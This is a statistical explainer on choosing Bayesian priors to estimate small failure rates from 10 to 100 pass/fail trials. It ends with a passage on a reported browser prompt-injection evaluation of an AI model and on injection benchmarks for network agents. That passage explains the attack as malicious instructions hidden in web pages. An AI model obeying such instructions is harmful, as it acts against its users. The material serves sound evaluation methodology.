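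*Matching prior pairs connecting Maximum A Posteriori estimation and posterior expectation* (Okudo and Yano, 2023) discusses a remedy that Druilhet and Marin proposed in 2007, which is to divide the posterior density by the Jeffreys prior before finding the peak. The resulting estimate is the same on every scale. But if the prior was already the Jeffreys prior, the division leaves only the likelihood, so the result is the maximum likelihood estimate, without the bias correction.

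Outside the natural scale, a Jeffreys penalty may only approximate Firth's correction. *Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation* (2025) studies a model in which the chance of a response levels off at high doses. The two methods give different equations for this model, but the paper reports that the Jeffreys penalty performs as well as Firth's correction in practice.

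With several parameters, Firth's correction may not correspond to any prior, because the slopes it requires may fail the integrability condition. *Mean and median bias reduction in generalized linear models* (2018) explains that Firth's adjusted score can still be used for estimates, intervals and tests, even without a corresponding penalized likelihood.

This helps with the comparison of two AI systems for which no prior could remove the bias of both p₁ and the ratio p₂/p₁. With k₁ and k₂ failures in n trials each, Firth's two equations give k₁/n for the first failure rate and

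k₂ / (k₁ + 1 − k₁/n)

for the ratio. Neither has a first-order bias. If the first system fails 10 times in 100 and the second 20 times, the estimated ratio is 1.83 instead of 2. The reduction offsets the tendency of k₂/k₁ to be too high on average, which arises because k₁ is in the denominator and an unusually small k₁ raises the ratio more than an unusually large one lowers it.

### Moment matching

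The gap between the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate is (1/(nI)) × [(log π)' + T/(2I)] plus smaller terms. A moment-matching prior sets the bracket to zero:

(log π)' = −T/(2I).

Under a moment-matching prior, the posterior mean agrees with the maximum likelihood estimate up to and including terms of order 1/n, so the two have the same first-order bias. For the failure rate p, that bias is zero, and the moment-matching prior is the Haldane prior.

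For the log-odds, T = −I' again leads to the Jeffreys prior. The posterior mode on this scale corrects the first-order bias of the maximum likelihood estimate, log(k/(n − k)), while the posterior mean reproduces the estimate with the same first-order bias.

The bias that the moment-matching prior inherits from maximum likelihood can be serious. Suppose testers score ten systems five times each, and each system's scores vary normally around its own mean with a common variance. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by 50, while an unbiased estimate would divide it by 40. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore 20% too low on average, and adding more systems does not help, because each one brings another unknown mean. The moment-matching prior for this model is proportional to the variance to the power −7, and it gives a posterior mean equal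 to this biased estimate.

Hartigan's 1998 maximum likelihood prior has a similar purpose to a moment-matching prior. A moment-matching prior changes with the scale because the posterior mean does, but Hartigan judged estimates by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which does not depend on the scale. For pass/fail trials, his prior is uniform on the log-odds, which makes it the Haldane prior whichever scale the analyst uses.

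### Why the unbiased prior is a product

The prior that removes the first-order bias of the posterior mean is the product of Firth's prior and the moment-matching prior. The proof takes one addition. The three conditions are

Firth: (log π)' = −(T/2 + C)/I

moment matching: (log π)' = −(T/2)/I

unbiased mean: (log π)' = −(T + C)/I.

The right-hand sides of the first two equations add up to that of the third. Adding the logarithms of two priors is the same as multiplying the priors, so the identity holds. Miyata and Yanagimoto state it for any number of parameters, provided that Firth's prior and the unbiased prior exist.

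Sakai, Matsuda and Kubokawa (2024) noticed the same connection in *Priors for Second-Order Unbiased Bayes Estimators*. In their interpretation, the moment-matching prior puts the posterior mean at the maximum likelihood estimate, and multiplying by Firth's prior then moves the mean by the amount needed to remove that estimate's bias. This works because the slope of the log prior shifts the mean and the mode equally, by (log π)'/(nI) to first order.

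The identity also explains the square. With one parameter, T = −I' − C, and substituting this into the first two conditions gives

Firth: (log π)' = I'/(2I) − C/(2I)

moment matching: (log π)' = I'/(2I) + C/(2I).

The term I'/(2I) is the slope of the log of the Jeffreys prior. Each prior is therefore proportional to the Jeffreys prior times an extra factor. The two factors are reciprocals up to a constant, so the product of the two priors is proportional to the square of the Jeffreys prior.

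On the log-odds scale, C = 0, so there is no tilt and both factors are the Jeffreys prior. On the scale of p, C = I', and the tilt is as steep as the Jeffreys prior, so it flattens Firth's prior to a uniform one and turns the moment-matching prior into the squared Jeffreys prior. The table shows the resulting densities for pass/fail data.

| Aim | Density for p | Density for the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
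| Mode without first-order bias (Firth) | 1: uniform, Beta(1, 1) | √(p(1 − p)): Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) |
| Mean equal to the maximum likelihood estimate (moment matching) | 1/(p(1 − p)): Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | √(p(1 − p)): Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) |
| Mean without first-order bias | 1/(p(1 − p)): Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | p(1 − p): uniform in p, Beta(1, 1) |

In each column, the last density is the product of the two above it. The densities must be multiplied on the scale of the estimate. Someone who wanted an unbiased estimate of the log-odds but multiplied two Jeffreys densities for p would get the Haldane prior instead of the uniform one.

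The tilts can appear even when the Jeffreys prior is flat. Miyata and Yanagimoto give the example of the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution often used for extreme values, with an unknown location μ. Its Fisher information is constant, so the Jeffreys prior and its square are both uniform, but Firth's prior is e^(−μ/2) and the moment-matching prior is e^(μ/2).

With several parameters, the product identity can hold even where squaring the Jeffreys prior fails. For the ten systems with a common variance, Firth's prior is proportional to the variance to the power 5. Multiplying it by the moment-matching prior gives the power −2, which is the correct prior for an unbiased posterior mean, whereas the squared Jeffreys prior has the power −12. Miyata and Yanagimoto object that Firth's prior puts unreasonably heavy weight on large variances, and the weight grows with the number of systems.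 Firth's prior gives the usual unbiased estimate here when used to correct the estimating equation, but it would be an odd description of anyone's beliefs about the variance.

### Mean or mode?

Because of the identity, an analyst can get nearly the same estimate from a mean or a mode by changing the prior. The table compares four estimates of the log-odds.

| Estimate of the log-odds | 1 failure in 20 | 10 failures in 100 |
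|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −2.944 | −2.197 |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | −2.908 | −2.197 |
| Firth's estimate (posterior mode, Jeffreys prior) | −2.565 | −2.154 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior on p | −2.548 | −2.154 |

The two pairs agree to three decimal places with 100 trials and remain close with 20. Software that maximizes a penalized likelihood needs the ordinary Jeffreys prior, while software that averages over the posterior needs its square. Using the square as a penalty gives p = (k + 1)/(n + 2), which overcorrects. With 100 trials and a true rate of 10%, it changes the first-order bias of the log-odds from −0.044 to +0.044.

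Okudo and Yano extend the idea to priors with no connection to bias. They pair any prior with a second prior whose posterior mode nearly equals the posterior mean under the first. This can save computing time, since in a logistic regression with 512 simulated observations, finding the posterior mean by sampling took 45.8 seconds, while finding the matching mode took 0.17 seconds. On real data about forged banknotes, the matching mode was closer to the posterior mean than the ordinary mode was, except in small samples, so it may be less reliable for evaluators with few trials.

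Miyata and Yanagimoto consider the posterior mean more promising than Firth's mode, because the mean minimizes the expected squared error under the posterior. Their simulation does little to support this. They fitted a logistic regression with three coefficients to 30 observations and repeated this 1,000 times. For a true coefficient of −1.25, the bias of the posterior mean was −0.878 under the squared Jeffreys prior, −0.925 under the ordinary one and −0.910 under a flat prior. All three biases are about 70% of the coefficient's size, and the flat prior did slightly better than the ordinary Jeffreys prior, contrary to the first-order theory. The simulation also left out Firth's mode, so it can't show whether the mean is better.

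### Priors for intervals

Evaluators often want a limit as well as an estimate, such as the value u that the failure rate θ lies below with 95% posterior probability. A probability-matching prior makes such limits accurate over repeated evaluations. The prior is first-order matching if the true θ lies below u in 95% of repeated evaluations, with an error that shrinks like 1/n, and the same holds for every other probability level. For most smooth priors the error shrinks only like 1/√n, a result Hartigan credits to a 1963 paper by Welch and Peers.

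With one parameter, the Jeffreys prior is the only first-order matching prior. Ghosh explains this intuitively by using the scale where the Fisher information is constant. On that scale, the maximum likelihood estimate is roughly normal, with the same variance whatever the parameter's true value. A flat prior there gives a posterior of the same shape and width, so the posterior limits agree with the classical ones. For pass/fail trials, this is the arcsine scale, and the Jeffreys prior is flat on it.

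First-order matching requires π/√I to be constant, while an unbiased posterior mean requires π/I to be constant, so one prior can satisfy both only if I is constant too. The conflict also follows from how the two properties respond to a change of scale. "The failure rate is below 5%" and "the log-odds are below −2.94" are the same statement, so a matching prior remains matching on every scale, whereas the prior for an unbiased mean has to change with the scale. Yoshioka and Tanaka (2025) also note the invariance of matching priors in *The differential structure shared by probability and moment matching priors*.

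For 100 trials at a true failure rate of 10%, replacing the Jeffreys prior with the Haldane prior lowers the posterior mean by about 0.4 percentage points, or 0.13 standard deviations. Based on the leading term of the error, a nominal 95% upper limit would exceed the true rate in about 93.6% of evaluations with the Haldane prior and 96.4% with the uniform prior. Actual coverage also jumps as the true rate changes, because the number of failures is a whole number.

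The Jeffreys prior's advantage is mostly confined to one-sided limits. In a two-sided interval with equal tails, the errors of order 1/√n at the two ends cancel, so other smooth priors do equally well to that order. A different prior can't improve the one-sided limits much further. Under a condition that Ghosh gives for exponential families, second-order matching, with an error that shrinks like n^(−3/2), requires I'/I^(3/2) to be constant on the log-odds scale. For pass/fail trials this quantity is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which varies with p, so no second-order matching prior exists.

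Sakai and colleagues conclude that the choice of prior should depend on whether the analyst wants an accurate point estimate or an accurate interval. Testers who want both can use two priors. After 1 failure in 20 trials, they could report the Haldane posterior mean of 5% along with the Jeffreys upper limit of about 18%, as long as they say that the two numbers come from different posteriors.

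## How large is the bias with 10 to 100 pass/fail trials?

The posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior overestimates a true failure rate of 1% by an average of 4.5 percentage points with 10 trials and 0.5 points with 100. The uniform prior nearly doubles both figures. These values are exact because the posterior mean for pass/fail trials is simple enough to average without a large-sample approximation.

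### The exact formulas

The Haldane, Jeffreys and uniform priors all have the form Beta(a, a), with a equal to 0, 1/2 and 1. After k failures in n trials, the posterior mean is (k + a)/(n + 2a). Only k varies between evaluations, with mean np and variance np(1 − p). The posterior mean therefore averages (np + a)/(n + 2a), and subtracting p gives

bias = a(1 − 2p) / (n + 2a).

Dividing k by n + 2a divides its variance by the square of that number:

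variance = np(1 − p) / (n + 2a)².

The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

mean squared error = [np(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)²] / (n + 2a)².

Lund University's lecture notes *Minimax Estimation* derive the corresponding error for any Beta(a, b) prior. The bias is (a(1 − p) − bp)/(n + a + b), which is zero only when p equals the prior mean, a/(a + b). The Jeffreys and uniform priors both have a mean of 50%, so they overstate failure rates below 50% and understate those above it. If a jailbreak works 99% of the time and testers try it 20 times, the uniform prior gives an average estimate of 94.5%. This makes the system look more than five times as likely to resist the jailbreak as it is.

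The table gives the average estimate, and the root mean squared error in percentage points. The Haldane figures use the raw proportion k/n, even for evaluations with no failures, where the Haldane posterior is improper and the estimate of 0% is a convention.

| Trials | True rate (also the Haldane average) | Average, Jeffreys | Average, uniform | Error, Haldane | Error, Jeffreys | Error, uniform |
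|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5.45% | 9.17% | 3.15 | 5.29 | 8.58 |
| 10 | 5% | 9.09% | 12.50% | 6.89 | 7.48 | 9.45 |
| 10 | 20% | 22.73% | 25.00% | 12.65 | 11.82 | 11.67 |
| 20 | 1% | 3.33% | 5.45% | 2.22 | 3.15 | 4.89 |
| 20 | 5% | 7.14% | 9.09% | 4.87 | 5.11 | 6.03 |
| 20 | 20% | 21.43% | 22.73% | 8.94 | 8.64 | 8.58 |
| 50 | 1% | 1.96% | 2.88% | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2.32 |
| 50 | 5% | 5.88% | 6.73% | 3.08 | 3.15 | 3.43 |
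| 50 | 20% | 20.59% | 21.15% | 5.66 | 5.58 | 5.56 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.49% | 1.96% | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 5% | 5.45% | 5.88% | 2.18 | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 20% | 20.30% | 20.59% | 4.00 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

Some of the averages repeat because the uniform prior needs twice as many trials as the Jeffreys prior to get the same bias. With 2n trials, the uniform prior has a bias of (1 − 2p)/(2n + 2), which is the Jeffreys bias with n trials. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (Kalina, 2025) nevertheless recommends setting a and b to at least 1, because smaller values can put the peak of the posterior at 0 or 1 when counts are very small.

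### Small in points, large in proportion

The first-order formula gives a bias of a(1 − 2p)/n. The exact bias has n + 2a in the denominator instead of n, so the approximation is too large by a fraction 2a/n. With 20 trials, that is 5% for the Jeffreys prior and 10% for the uniform prior, whatever the failure rate. The approximation is no worse when failures are rare because the posterior mean is a linear function of k, so its bias depends only on the average of k. The log-odds are not linear in k, so their first-order formula can be less accurate when failures are rare.

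As a proportion of the true failure rate p, the bias is roughly a/(np) when p is small, where np is the expected number of failures. At a 1% failure rate, keeping the bias to a tenth of the true rate takes 489 trials with the Jeffreys prior and 978 with the uniform prior. At a 0.1% rate, the same limit takes 4,989 trials with the Jeffreys prior.

The estimate's total error, including random scatter, follows a similar pattern. In *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016) show that the data a Bayesian needs to estimate a very small probability p to within a given percentage can be stated as a minimum expected number of failures that does not depend on p. This holds for a wide class of priors, including every Beta prior with positive a and b. With the uniform prior, 2/ε³ expected failures guarantee a relative error below ε with probability at least 1 −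 ε. For ε = 50%, that means 16 expected failures, or 1,600 trials at a 1% rate. The guarantee rests on a crude inequality, so fewer trials may be enough in practice. But Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that no weaker kind of condition would work, such as one that let the expected number of failures fall towards zero as n grows.

They point out that if p = 1/n, the mean squared error under the uniform prior shrinks like 1/n², faster than the usual 1/n. But the failure rate shrinks too, so the root mean squared error stays at about 1.4 times the true rate, as in the table's row for 100 trials at 1%.

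This bias is harmless if testers only want to rank systems tested equally often. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating language models by their posterior means under a uniform prior, and proves that these means rank models exactly as average accuracy does. But the bias makes relative differences between systems look smaller. With 20 trials each, systems with true failure rates of 1% and 5% get average estimates of 5.5% and 9.1%, so a fivefold difference looks less than twofold.

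When systems have different numbers of trials, the prior can even reverse the order of their estimated failure rates. A system with 0 failures in 10 trials has a lower raw failure rate than one with 1 failure in 50, but its estimate is higher under both the uniform prior (8.3% versus 3.8%) and the Jeffreys prior (4.5% versus 2.9%).

### When the bias is worth having

Kalina gives the usual argument for accepting some bias, which is that maximum likelihood estimates vary too much in small samples and a small bias can greatly reduce that variation. For pass/fail trials, a Beta(a, a) prior reduces the estimate's standard deviation by a fraction 2a/(n + 2a) at every failure rate. With 20 trials, the reduction is 4.8% for the Jeffreys prior and 9.1% for the uniform prior. The bias from either prior is zero at a failure rate of 50% and largest near 0% and 100%.

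So the prior helps in the middle of the range and hurts at the ends. Comparing its mean squared error with that of the raw proportion, p(1 − p)/n, shows that the prior does better when

p(1 − p) > a / (4(1 + a + a/n)).

With 20 trials, the Jeffreys prior has a smaller error than the raw proportion if the true failure rate is between 9.0% and 91.0%, and the uniform prior does if it is between 14.2% and 85.8%. With more trials, the lower limits rise only slightly, toward 9.2% and 14.6%. The uniform prior's error falls below the Jeffreys prior's at a true rate of about 18%, so the uniform prior has the smallest error in the table at 20%.

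The Jeffreys and uniform priors can increase error much more than they can reduce it. With 20 trials and a true rate of 1%, the root mean squared error is 42% higher with the Jeffreys prior than with the raw proportion, and more than twice as high with the uniform prior. At a true rate of 20%, the Jeffreys prior reduces the error by only 3%. However, error at a single low rate is a poor guide on its own, because always reporting 0% would give a lower error than the raw proportion when the true rate is 1%.

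Real AI evaluations illustrate the middle of the range. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition to predict whether an AI system will succeed on benchmark items after seeing between 0 and 31 of its results. Their prediction is the posterior mean under a Beta prior worth two trials, whose mean they estimated from millions of public results. They scored it by squared error, averaged over the different numbers of results seen. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

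On 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, the prior based on public results scored 0.2003, no better than a uniform prior, which scored 0.1996 (lower is better). Reducing the weight of the public-results prior from two trials to one, the weight of the Jeffreys prior, gave a slightly worse 0.2024. These differences are weak evidence because they are small and the method was tuned on the same 79 pairs, but they fit the theory. The average rate in the public data was 50.7%, counting each benchmark equally, so a pull towards 50% does little harm there.

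Ergun and colleagues calculate that after 31 results, moving the prior mean from 10% to 90% changes their prediction by only 4.8 percentage points. They present this as robustness, which is reasonable for success rates around 50%. But 4.8 points is nearly five times a failure rate of 1%, so this robustness does not carry over to rare failures.

A cautious tester might instead want the minimax estimate, which has the smallest worst-case error over all failure rates. The Lund notes show that a = √n/2 gives this estimate, because it makes the mean squared error the same at every p. With 20 trials, the root mean squared error is then 9.1 percentage points everywhere, while the raw proportion's error rises to 11.2 at a failure rate of 50%. But this prior adds 2.2 imaginary failures, and its average estimate is 10% when the true rate is 1%.

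The notes also show that the raw proportion becomes the minimax estimate if the loss is the squared error divided by p(1 − p). Under that loss, an error of one percentage point counts about 25 times as much at a failure rate of 1% as at 50%. Testers therefore can't use minimax reasoning to choose a prior until they have decided how much errors at low rates matter.

### Why no proper prior is exactly unbiased

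Reducing the parameter a lowers the bias, but no proper prior can remove it entirely. If a system never fails, every evaluation of it gives k = 0, so an unbiased estimate must be 0% whenever k = 0. A posterior mean is 0% only if the posterior puts all its probability on p = 0. But if the prior gives any probability to rates strictly between 0 and 1, the posterior does too, because a system with such a rate can pass all n trials by luck. The MIT lecture notes *Bayes estimation* (2003) use this argument to show that k/n is not the posterior mean under any such prior. Every such prior therefore overstates failure rates that are close enough to zero.

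This agrees with the general proof that a posterior mean under a proper prior can be unbiased only if it is exactly right every time. Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, states this condition as zero Bayes risk, where Bayes risk is the mean squared error averaged over the prior.

Zero risk is possible only in pathological cases. Hoff's example is a prior that gives probability 1/2 to p = 0 and 1/2 to p = 1. Under this prior, the system either always fails or never does, and a single trial shows which. The raw proportion k/n therefore equals the posterior mean after 0 or n failures. Every other result has probability zero under this prior, so Bayes's rule doesn't define a posterior mean for it, and k/n is as good an estimate as any.

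*Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors* (Consonni and Veronese, 1993) recounts a 1988 proof by Bickel and Mallows that rules out exceptions if the parameter has a finite prior mean or cannot be negative. A failure rate meets both conditions. Parameters that can take any value, positive or negative, might allow more exceptions.

The Haldane prior is closer to Hoff's example than it looks. A proper prior close to it, Beta(0.01, 0.01), gives about 48% probability each to failure rates below 1% and above 99%. As both parameters shrink toward zero, the prior approaches the two points in Hoff's example. Consonni and Veronese treat improper priors as limits of this kind. They prove that if such a prior makes the estimate unbiased and the parameter has a finite average, then under that prior the estimate is almost certain to be arbitrarily close to the true value. So the Haldane prior avoids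 bias by giving intermediate failure rates negligible prior probability.

A proper prior can make the bias of the posterior mean as small as an analyst wants. With 20 trials and a true rate of 1%, Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives a bias of 0.05 percentage points. The theorem covers only the posterior mean, and other estimates from a proper prior can be unbiased, such as the posterior mode under the uniform prior, which equals k/n. In *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, Bickel and Blackwell extend the theorem to some losses other than squared error and give counterexamples that show its limits.

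### A deliberate bias in automated driving

Safety engineers sometimes want an estimate that is too high. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the development and regulatory approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. Werling and colleagues estimate the probability that a component fails when the car needs it with (k + 1)/(n + 2), the posterior mean under the uniform prior. They object that the raw proportion does not account for the uncertainty from limited data, and they call the prior mean of 1/2 "generally conservative".

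In one simplified example, engineers re-enact a dangerous situation 1,000 times, and three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The formula gives miss rates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, compared with raw proportions of 0%, 0.1% and 0.2%. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the obstacle. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability of this is 11 in a million, compared with 2 in a million using the raw proportions.

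The bias grows when engineers combine estimates this way. If each sensor's true miss rate were 0.1%, each estimate would average 0.2%, and the estimated probability that braking fails would average about four times the true value.

Werling and colleagues give two reasons for the higher estimate, but only the conservative prior mean explains it. The other reason, uncertainty, does not raise the estimate by itself. After 2 failures in 1,000 trials, the Haldane posterior has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, yet its mean is still 0.2%, the observed rate. The formula's estimate is higher because it adds an imaginary failure, which has a much larger effect when there are few trials. At a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is about 1.1 times the true rate with 1,000 trials and 5.5 times with 20.

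For components that work continuously, the framework estimates failures per hour as (k + 1)/T, where T is the number of hours of testing. After 2,000 hours without a failure, the estimate is one failure per 2,000 hours. Since k averages T times the true rate, the estimate is too high by exactly 1/T on average, however often the component fails. In contrast, (k + 1)/(n + 2) is too low on average when the true failure probability is above 50%.

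## What happens when failures are rare or none is seen?

When failures are rare, the accuracy of an estimate depends mainly on np, the expected number of failures, and much less on the number of trials n. With 20 trials and a true failure rate p of 1%, np is only 0.2. Two log-odds estimates with no first-order bias are then both too high by more than 1 on average, which roughly triples the estimated odds of failure. About four in five such evaluations have no failures, and in those the prior largely determines the estimate.

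### The conditions behind the first-order formula

Miyata and Yanagimoto prove their formula for the bias of the posterior mean under eight conditions, A1 to A8. The table shows how these conditions apply to independent pass/fail trials with a true failure rate strictly between 0 and 1.

| Condition | In plain words | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Every outcome is possible at every parameter value, and the likelihood and prior are smooth | Yes |
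| A2 | Near the true value, the first six derivatives of the average log-likelihood stay bounded | Yes |
| A3 | Near the true value, the average log-likelihood stays clearly curved | Yes |
| A4 | Wrong values fit clearly worse in the long run, and some fixed number of trials is sure to give a proper posterior with a finite mean | Yes for the Jeffreys and uniform priors, no for the Haldane prior |
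| A5 | The trials are independent, and the averages in the formula are finite | Yes |
| A6, A7 | The errors of the Laplace approximation stay under control when averaged over evaluations | Yes for the uniform prior when estimating p; otherwise 0 failures makes a term infinite or undefined |
| A8 | The bias of the maximum likelihood estimate follows the standard first-order formula | Yes for p, no for the log-odds |

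The theorem as written therefore doesn't cover the two main results for pass/fail trials. The Haldane prior for p doesn't satisfy A4 because its posterior is improper until the first failure, and any fixed number of trials can all be passes. For the log-odds, A8 doesn't hold because the maximum likelihood estimate can be infinite. Exact calculations still confirm both results without the theorem, provided that an undefined estimate under the Haldane prior is counted as 0.

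A1, A2 and A5 also do not hold if the true rate is exactly 0, because a failure is then impossible, the true value lies at the edge of its range, and the Fisher information 1/(p(1 − p)) is infinite.

Even when all eight conditions hold, they don't guarantee that the formula is accurate for 20 trials. Most of them describe limits as n grows, and none gives a sample size at which the formula becomes accurate. A2, for example, requires only that the derivatives have some finite bound. The sixth derivative of the average log-likelihood is about 7,700 in size at a failure rate of 50% and about 1.2 trillion at 1%, and both satisfy A2. Miyata and Yanagimoto suggest looking for conditions that are easier to check.

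### The expected number of failures

The expected number of failures is 0.2 in 20 trials at a true failure rate of 1%, in 2,000 trials at 0.01%, and in 2 million trials at one in 10 million. The Jeffreys posterior mean averages 3.3 times the true rate in the first case and 3.5 times in the other two, so even 100,000 times as many trials do not reduce the relative bias when the failure rate is lower by the same factor.

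At small p, the relative bias of the Jeffreys posterior mean is roughly 1/(2np). If np stays fixed as n grows, the relative bias stays at about 250% for np = 0.2, 50% for np = 1 and 10% for np = 5, because the bias and p both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

This pattern arises because, when p is small, the number of failures nearly follows a Poisson distribution that depends only on np. The chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−np), or 82%, 37% and 0.7% for the three values of np. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same 0.7% for 1,000 trials at a rate of 0.5%, where np is 5.

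The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the same product of failure rate and number of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how well two failure rates explain a result with no failures. After 520 prompts, a rate of 0.1% is still 0.77 times as likely to produce that result as a rate of 0.05%. The two rates are hard to tell apart because testers would expect only 0.52 failures at the higher rate and 0.26 at the lower.

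When failures are rare, a large number of trials does not weaken the prior's influence. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, measures this influence by the posterior probability that the true rate is above the raw proportion. With a uniform prior and one failure, this probability is 59% for 3 trials and rises to 74% as the number of trials grows without limit. The prior adds one imaginary failure to the one real failure, and more passes do not change that ratio.

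### Log-odds with 20, 100 and 500 trials

The table gives the exact bias of three estimates of the log-odds at a true failure rate of 1%, where the log-odds are −4.60.

| Trials | Expected failures | Evaluations with no failures | Firth's estimate | Posterior mean, uniform prior on p | Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% | +1.10 | +1.20 | +0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | +0.17 | +0.22 | −0.48 |
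| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | −0.002 | +0.001 | −0.12 |

Firth's estimate and the posterior mean under the uniform prior are both free of first-order bias. With 500 trials they are almost exactly unbiased, but with 20 trials they are far too high, because even 0 failures gives an estimate above the truth. In that case, Firth's estimate is −3.71 and the posterior mean is −3.60, which convert to failure rates of 2.4% and 2.7%.

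With 20 trials, the ordinary Jeffreys prior does best, but only by coincidence, since it does not remove the first-order bias of the posterior mean. The first-order formula predicts a bias of −2.47, and the actual bias is +0.02 only because two large errors cancel. The estimate is too low after 0 failures (−4.96) and much too high after one (−2.91). With 100 trials the errors no longer cancel, and the predicted bias of −0.49 is nearly right.

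For the uniform prior the bias has an exact formula. The posterior mean of the log-odds is H(k) − H(n − k), where H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k and H(0) is 0. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

bias = Σ [(1 − p)^j − p^j] / j, summed over all j greater than n.

At any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1, this sum shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the prior removes every term of the series in powers of 1/n. Even so, the bias with 20 trials at a rate of 1% is still +1.20. The remaining bias is roughly e^(−np)/(np) once np is large, which no series in powers of 1/n can represent. When p is small, the sum depends almost entirely on np. For example, np is 1 both for 20 trials at 5% and for 100 trials at 1%, and the biases are +0.20 and +0.22.

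The uncorrected estimate, log(k/(n − k)), is minus infinity after 0 failures, so it has no finite average at any sample size. This is true even with 5,000 trials at a 1% failure rate, where the chance of no failures is below one in 10^21, because any nonzero chance of an infinite value rules out a finite average.

When failures are rare, leaving out the infinite estimates makes the average of the rest too high. With 20 trials at a 1% failure rate, the finite log-odds estimates average −2.87, which is too high by 1.72. The first-order formula predicts that the uncorrected estimate will be too low by 2.47, so it gets even the direction of the bias wrong.

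### When the Haldane posterior has no mean

After 0 failures in n trials, the Haldane posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(n−1)/p. Near p = 0 it grows like 1/p, so the area under it is infinite and no rescaling can make the total probability 1.

With 20 trials at a true rate of 1%, this leaves 82% of evaluations without a posterior mean. The other 18% have at least one failure each, so their estimates are at least 5%. They average

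0.01 / (1 − 0.99^20) = 0.055,

or 5.5 times the true rate. The average is worse than that of the Jeffreys posterior mean, which is 3.3%.

Software that skips undefined values would make this error automatically. In a benchmark with 50 categories of 20 trials each and a true failure rate of 1% in every category, only about nine categories would have an estimate, and the average of those nine estimates would be about 5.5%. Sampling software can fail less visibly, because a sampler that works on the log-odds scale can drift towards minus infinity and return a number that depends on how long it ran.

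Meng and Zaslavsky's convention of recording the undefined estimate as 0 removes the bias, because 82% of evaluations at 0% and 18% at an average of 5.5% give an overall average of 1%.

But the estimate is 0 after 2 trials without a failure and also after 2 million, so it doesn't show how much testing took place. Testers who treated it as a full posterior would have to report an upper limit of 0% in both cases.

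Replacing the Haldane prior with a nearby proper prior makes the posterior valid but keeps most of this overconfidence. Under Beta(0.001, 0.001), the posterior probability that the failure rate is below one in a million is 98.6% after a single pass. Kerman gives the general form of this example and calls such a conclusion excessively informative.

### No successful attack in 129 scenarios

Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 5, while using a web browser, would follow malicious instructions hidden in the pages it read, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in July, reports that attacks succeeded in 0 of 129 scenarios when a set of safeguards called auto mode was switched on.

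The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that the attack success rate "hit zero percent across 129 test scenarios", but only with auto mode on.

Each trial in this evaluation was a scenario with ten attack attempts. Anthropic counted a scenario as a failure if at least one attempt succeeded, and a program inside each environment checked for success. The failure rate p is therefore the chance that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once in a scenario of this kind. The environments were curated so that the model always saw the attack, and the attacks came from professional red-teamers.

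The table compares four ways to summarize 0 failures in 129 scenarios. The last column applies each summary to a second set of 129 scenarios of the same kind.

| Summary | Value | What it assumes about p | Chance that the next 129 are also clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion, 0/129 | 0% | Nothing as an unbiased estimate; as a belief, that attacks never succeed | 100% |
| Jeffreys posterior mean, 0.5/130 | 0.38% | Beta(1/2, 1/2), or half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary pass | 71% |
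| Uniform posterior mean, 1/131 | 0.76% | Beta(1, 1), or one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass | 50% |
| 95% upper limit | 2.3% | No prior | 5% if p is at the limit |

Unlike the other three, the upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%. For 129 scenarios, solving (1 − p)^129 = 0.05 gives 2.3%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when the number of trials, n, is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 129 scenarios it also gives 2.3%, but for 20 clean trials it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%.

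Lower rates are also compatible with the result. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would show no failures in 27% of such evaluations, and one with a rate of 0.5% would show none in 52%.

Published limits are not always comparable, because they can be calculated with different methods. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection in agents that manage computer networks, reports 0 unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, with an upper 95% bound of 1.58%. That bound comes from the Wilson interval, a two-sided interval based on a normal approximation. The rule of three would give 1.25%. For Anthropic's 129 scenarios, the Wilson interval would give an upper bound of 2.9%.

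Counting attempts instead of scenarios would give 1,290 trials, ten in each of 129 scenarios, and lower the Jeffreys estimate to 0.04% and the upper limit to 0.23%. But this treats the ten attempts in a scenario as independent, and the card contains evidence against that. Without the safeguards, about 48 attempts (3.7%) succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

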